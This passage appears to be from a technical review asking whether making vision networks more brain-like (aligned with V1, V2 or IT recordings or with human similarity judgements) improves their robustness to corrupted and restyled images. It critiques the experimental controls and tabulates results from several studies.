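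*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a way to decide when two networks are too close to tell apart. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues scored 47 networks against fMRI recordings of ten people. They then repeatedly resampled the ten people with replacement and recalculated the best network's average score each time, which gave a 95% interval for that score. They treated any network whose average fell inside the interval as effectively equivalent to the best.

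Most brain regions had several such networks, which differed in design, training data and training task. An engineer using these scores to find the most robust network would have no reason to pick one over another. However, the method may overstate the number of ties. All networks were scored on the same ten people, and noisy recordings from one person lower every network's score. Comparing networks person by person would cancel much of this shared variation and might separate some that are tied under the interval.

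The team found differences among the tied networks with another measure. For each brain region, they recorded how well one person's responses in that region matched another person's responses in each of the 19 regions studied. This profile was similar from person to person. They made the same kind of profile for each network and compared it with the brain's. Networks that were tied on the ordinary score often had quite different profiles, and the V-JEPA video networks, which had the best ordinary scores overall, were no longer candidates for most regions. The study did not test robustness, so it is an open question whether networks with more brain-like profiles are also more accurate on shifted images.

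Trained and untrained networks can even have similar neural predictivity scores. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* compared trained and untrained versions of four network designs on how well they predicted human fMRI responses to 515 photographs in V1 to V4. In some cases the two versions predicted the responses about equally well. An untrained network recognises objects at chance level with or without fog, so in those cases the score could not show whether a network can classify images at all, let alone whether it does so robustly.

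## Does making a model more brain-like make it more robust?

Making a network more brain-like has usually improved its accuracy on corrupted or restyled images by a few percentage points at most, and the improvement has rarely increased with the brain score. The main exceptions are two experiments that trained networks directly on monkey recordings, one from IT and one from V1. Networks with a built-in imitation of V1 also gain a little accuracy, but some of them gain more when researchers make the imitation less like V1.

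### What a fair test needs

When a study compares many networks, differences in size, training images or general accuracy may explain a correlation between brain scores and robustness. An intervention study instead changes one network to resemble the brain more closely and compares its accuracy under shift with that of the original. Size and training images stay roughly the same, so they cannot explain much of the difference in accuracy.

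Making a model more brain-like may also change it in other ways. Suppose researchers add a layer that imitates V1, and the layer also blurs the image slightly. Accuracy on noisy images may rise because of the blur, and any other blurring layer would have worked as well. The test therefore needs a control network that gets the same treatment without the brain data. For networks trained on neural recordings, a good control is to shuffle the recordings, so that the response to a photograph of a dog is paired with a photograph of a lorry. Shuffling preserves the range and variability of the responses but removes their connection to the images.

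Researchers also have to measure the brain score, because a layer modelled on V1 does not necessarily raise it. Ideally, they would make several versions of the model with different scores and check whether robustness rises with the score. They also have to keep clean accuracy constant or adjust for it in the analysis. Few of the experiments below meet all of these conditions.

### Training on IT recordings

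Besides their correlation across 155 models, Gusti Bagus and colleagues report an intervention on one network, CORnet-S, whose four main blocks stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. They took a version already trained on ImageNet and continued training it on two goals together, classifying ImageNet photographs and making the activations of its IT block more similar to recordings from monkey IT. They measured similarity by centred kernel alignment, which in its usual linear form is

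CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X contains the network's activations and Y the neural responses. Each has one row per image, with the average of each column subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the network and the neural responses represent the relations between images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

IT alignment and average accuracy on the 12 unfamiliar image styles both rose during this training, and the two correlated at r = 0.67. Neither changed when the team continued training on ImageNet alone, so extra training by itself does not produce the gain. This control makes the result the best evidence so far that IT-likeness helps with new styles.

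The correlation of 0.67 is less informative than the control because it apparently comes from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The gain is also small, since the axis labels on the published curves go no higher than 0.60 and guessing would give 0.50.

Three gaps in the design leave room for other explanations. The team did not report a control with shuffled recordings, so a similarity loss with some other target might have worked equally well. They also did not report clean accuracy or specify which images the monkeys saw during the recordings used for training. If these were the rendered objects of the HvM set, the aligned network, unlike the ImageNet-only network, had already trained on the kind of image the team later used to train the decoder.

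The method builds on *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022), which reports that aligning networks with IT made them behave more like people and resist adversarial attacks better. This supports the idea that IT data can change a network's behavior, but resistance to attacks is a poor predictor of accuracy on images with noise or fog.

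Alignment with human recordings also improves adversarial robustness, according to Shao, Ren and colleagues. The cause may be that neural data push a network towards low spatial frequencies, which attacks disturb less. However, Shao and colleagues point out that recent work has found that people rely on a narrow band of frequencies instead. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) treats the frequency shift and the robustness gain as separable in networks guided by neural data. If they are, brain data could make a network more resistant to attacks without the losses on fog and low contrast that a preference for low frequencies tends to bring.

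### Training on V1 recordings

The experiment that comes closest to a fair test is by Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training images in 200 categories, converted to greyscale. The procedure was as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict the responses of 458 V1 neurons in two macaques to about 24,000 ImageNet photographs.
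2. They used this network to predict how the neurons would respond to every Tiny ImageNet training image. This gave them as many neural targets as category labels, without the random variation of real neurons.
3. They trained a standard design, VGG-19, to classify the images and predict these responses at the same time. The two tasks shared the network's early layers.
4. They tested the result on 14 of the usual 15 corruptions, none of which had appeared in training. They left out glass blur because it takes too long to compute.

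The co-trained network was more accurate than an ordinary VGG-19 on nine of the 14 corruptions. It improved on noise, blur and digital corruptions but not on weather. A control trained on shuffled responses showed no improvement, so the benefit depended on pairing each image with its own response.

Safarani and colleagues also varied the balance between the two tasks, using 12 settings with five random starts each, and then regressed robustness on clean accuracy and V1 predictivity. The better a network predicted V1, the more robust it was at a given clean accuracy. The coefficient for V1 predictivity was 54.72 with real responses and 0.26 with shuffled ones, though the exact ratio means little because a coefficient depends on the scale and range of the scores.

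Smoothing is the obvious alternative explanation, since the gains appeared on noise and blur but not on the weather group, which includes fog and brightness. Safarani and colleagues tested it by reconstructing noisy images from the activations of the shared layers, limiting total contrast so that each reconstruction kept only what the layer was most sensitive to. They then gave the original noisy images the same mix of spatial frequencies as the reconstructions. If the co-trained network only filtered out fine detail, the two sets of images should have looked alike. Instead, the reconstructions had less background noise and clearer edges. They conclude that a change in frequency preference may contribute but does not explain everything. This is reasonable, though the comparison was largely visual and covered one type of noise.

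In the same study, the team also trained a network on corrupted images, used its early layers to generate artificial "neural responses" to clean images, and co-trained a new network on those responses. The new network became almost as robust as its teacher without training on any corrupted images. Co-training can therefore pass on robustness from any suitable source, not only the brain. The V1 experiment shows that neural recordings are one such source, but showing that they are special would require a control with an ordinary network as the teacher.

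A mouse study provides some independent support. Safarani and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2019) pushed networks towards the representations of mouse V1, which made them more robust to Gaussian noise and to attacks on small greyscale images. Shuffled data did not bring similar benefits in that study either.

### Building a V1 stage into the network

Dapello and colleagues took a different approach in 2020, after finding the correlation between V1 match and resistance to attacks across 30 networks. They replaced a network's first layers with a fixed simulation of V1. The simulation has filters that respond to stripes of particular orientations, widths and sizes, followed by simulated simple and complex V1 cells and random noise. The rest of the network learns from ImageNet in the usual way.

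The published gain of 18 percentage points is the average of a 34.7-point gain in accuracy under adversarial attack and a 1.2-point gain on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Accuracy under attack therefore accounts for about 97% of the average gain. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%.

The team then removed or altered one component at a time, producing six versions that they describe as poorer approximations of V1. If V1-likeness caused the gain on corruptions, all six should have done worse on them.

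| Change to the V1 stage | Change in ImageNet-C accuracy (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove high-frequency filters | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Remove random noise | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Remove complex cells | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Remove low-frequency filters | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Draw filter settings uniformly | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Remove simple cells | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Three of the changes helped and three hurt. Removing the random noise raised accuracy on corrupted images but barely changed the V1 score, so neither the noise nor the score is a good explanation for the small gain on corruptions.

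*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) followed up on the uniform settings. In real V1, a neuron's preferred stripe width is related to the size of the area it responds to, so some combinations are common and others hardly occur. The researchers built one version with filter settings drawn from measured V1 distributions and another with settings drawn uniformly and independently from the same range. They left out the random noise, used a ResNet18 for the later layers, and trained four copies of each version on Tiny ImageNet. The uniform version is a good control because it has the same number and type of filters and differs only in how their settings are distributed.

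| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary ResNet18 | Uniform settings | Biological settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 57.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.8 |
| Snow | 23.2 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fog | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Contrast | 9.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| JPEG compression | 31.7 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 22.1 | 21.8 | 23.9 |

The biological version was more accurate than the uniform one on all 15 corruptions, by 2.1 points on average. It was also 0.9 points more accurate on clean images, but if accuracy on corrupted images stayed in proportion to clean accuracy, that would account for only about 0.35 points of the difference.

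Barbulescu and colleagues reject the idea that the biological version simply acts as a smoothing filter, because both versions have similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the biological one is marginally better on clean images. That argument is incomplete, since their analysis also shows that the filters with most influence on later layers prefer somewhat lower frequencies in the biological version. The results for individual corruptions are better evidence for their conclusion. When Yin and colleagues filtered out high frequencies, accuracy fell on fog, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression and rose most on glass blur. The biological version did better than the uniform one on all four corruptions where filtering reduced accuracy, and by only 0.4 points on glass blur.

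This is good evidence that the mix of filters matters. But the experiment did not include a brain score for either version, so it cannot show whether the gain in robustness tracks neural predictivity.

### Adding the stages before V1

Signals from the eye pass through the retina and a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus before they reach V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, placed a simulation of these stages in front of the simulated V1. The simulation adjusts for overall brightness, compares each point with its surroundings, evens out local contrast and adds noise. They measured V1 match by ordinary neural predictivity and by a tuning score, which compares 22 response properties of the network's units with those of V1 neurons. The last column below averages results on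 five test sets of cartoons, drawings, sketches and other restyled images, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Network | V1 predictivity | V1 tuning score | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Restyled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.271 | 0.637 | 75.4 | 38.8 | 33.4 |
| With V1 stage | 0.375 | 0.754 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| With subcortical and V1 stages | 0.364 | 0.826 | 70.4 | 41.9 | 38.1 |

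The subcortical stage raised accuracy on corrupted and restyled images while V1 predictivity fell slightly. Robustness rose with the tuning score, but three networks are too few to establish a relation, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points at each step. When Piper and colleagues removed the V1 stage, leaving only the subcortical one, accuracy on corrupted images rose again to 42.7%, the highest of any version. The V1 stage was therefore unnecessary for the gain on corruptions.

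Smoothing explains a good deal of the change in robustness. Piper and colleagues say that the subcortical filters reduce high-frequency noise. Between the ordinary ResNet50 and the full model, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 39.6% on the noise corruptions but fell from 36.1% to 30.6% on the weather corruptions. Smoothing needs no brain data, and the training scheme in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, which blurs images during training, also lowered error on most corruption types. Gains on restyled images are harder to explain by smoothing, and they were uneven. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one set of drawings and by 2.7 on ImageNet-R, but fell by 0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

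Training on altered images helped far more. PRIME, a method that applies random transformations to the training images, raised the ordinary ResNet50 from 39.1% to 52.6% on ImageNet-C without lowering clean accuracy. Adding the V1 stage to PRIME gave 53.4%, and adding both stages gave 53.2%. For a model already trained on altered images, adding the brain-inspired stages would improve accuracy on corruptions by less than a point and lower it on clean images by two to four points.

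### Raising the V1 score without a gain in robustness

*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* provides the clearest case of neural predictivity improving without a gain in robustness. One of its modifications to a ResNet50 was cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the image a disproportionate share of the layer, as V1 does. V1 predictivity rose from 0.295 to 0.370, but accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. Tuned normalisation, a form of competition between units, was the only modification that improved average accuracy on corrupted images. It lowered V1 predictivity to 0.274, and its accuracy gain of half a percentage point was no larger than the variation between training runs.

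Across the seven networks for which the paper reports both V1 predictivity and accuracy on corrupted images, the two correlate at about −0.98. This does not mean that matching V1 makes networks fragile, because all seven lose about 46 points between clean and corrupted images. The three networks with cortical magnification are less accurate on clean images as well as corrupted ones. Cortical magnification made recognition worse in general, probably because it gives less detail to objects away from the centre, and the higher V1 scores did not offset this.

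### A V2-like stage learned without brain data

Training methods can also raise a brain score without using neural recordings. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, trained the first two layers of an AlexNet separately. Each layer learned to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same image patch, with larger patches and larger alterations for the second layer. They then froze both layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet labels.

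| Network | V2 predictivity | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on distorted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 0.353 | 59.0 | 44.3 |
| Adversarially trained AlexNet | 0.397 | 39.9 | 39.1 |
| AlexNet with the V2-like stage | 0.417 | 52.7 | 49.2 |

The V2-like stage raised accuracy on the 17 distorted datasets of Geirhos and colleagues by 4.9 points but lowered it on clean images by 6.3 points. Better V2 predictivity alone does not bring this benefit, since the adversarially trained network also predicts V2 better than the ordinary AlexNet but is much less accurate on distorted images. An AlexNet with the simulated V1 stage from 2020 reached only 40.7% on the same distorted images.

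It may matter which neurons a network predicts. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the quarter of V2 neurons a simple V1 model explains best with the quarter it explains worst. Adversarial training improved the score mainly through the V1-like neurons. The new method did as well on those and was about five points better on the neurons the V1 model explains worst. A median over all neurons hides this difference. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization*, a classifier built on the V2-like layer generalised to distorted images better than classifiers built on the model's other layers.

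The training method may also explain the gain more simply. It randomly changed the brightness and contrast of image patches and added Gaussian noise to one of the two versions of each patch. The layers therefore learned directly to ignore noise, and the test includes noisy and low-contrast images. A control trained without these alterations, or with the same alterations but a poor match to V2, would show how much of the gain comes from the V2-like features.

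Making networks robust and then checking how well they match the brain gives no more support for a general link. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that nine adversarially trained networks became very similar to one another and less similar to ordinary networks, but no closer to monkey V4 and IT.

### Tuning to human similarity judgements

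Researchers can also make a network more human-like without recordings, by training it to judge the similarity of images as people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) fine-tuned several kinds of network this way and tested them on BREEDS, four benchmarks in which the training and test images come from different subgroups of the same category, such as different breeds of dog. Fine-tuning significantly improved accuracy on all four benchmarks for every type of network, and the gains were especially large for an ordinary image classifier. Every network also improved on a separate robustness test.

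Fine-tuning on human judgements targets a behavioural kind of brain-likeness, and its effect is more consistent across networks than that of any built-in V1 stage. However, the shift in BREEDS is milder than a change of style, and the images contain no added noise, blur or fog. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on other downstream recognition tasks, so the gain on BREEDS may partly reflect more generally useful features. Comparing effective robustness before and after fine-tuning would separate this general improvement from a gain in robustness, and fine-tuning on shuffled judgements would show whether the human data are responsible.
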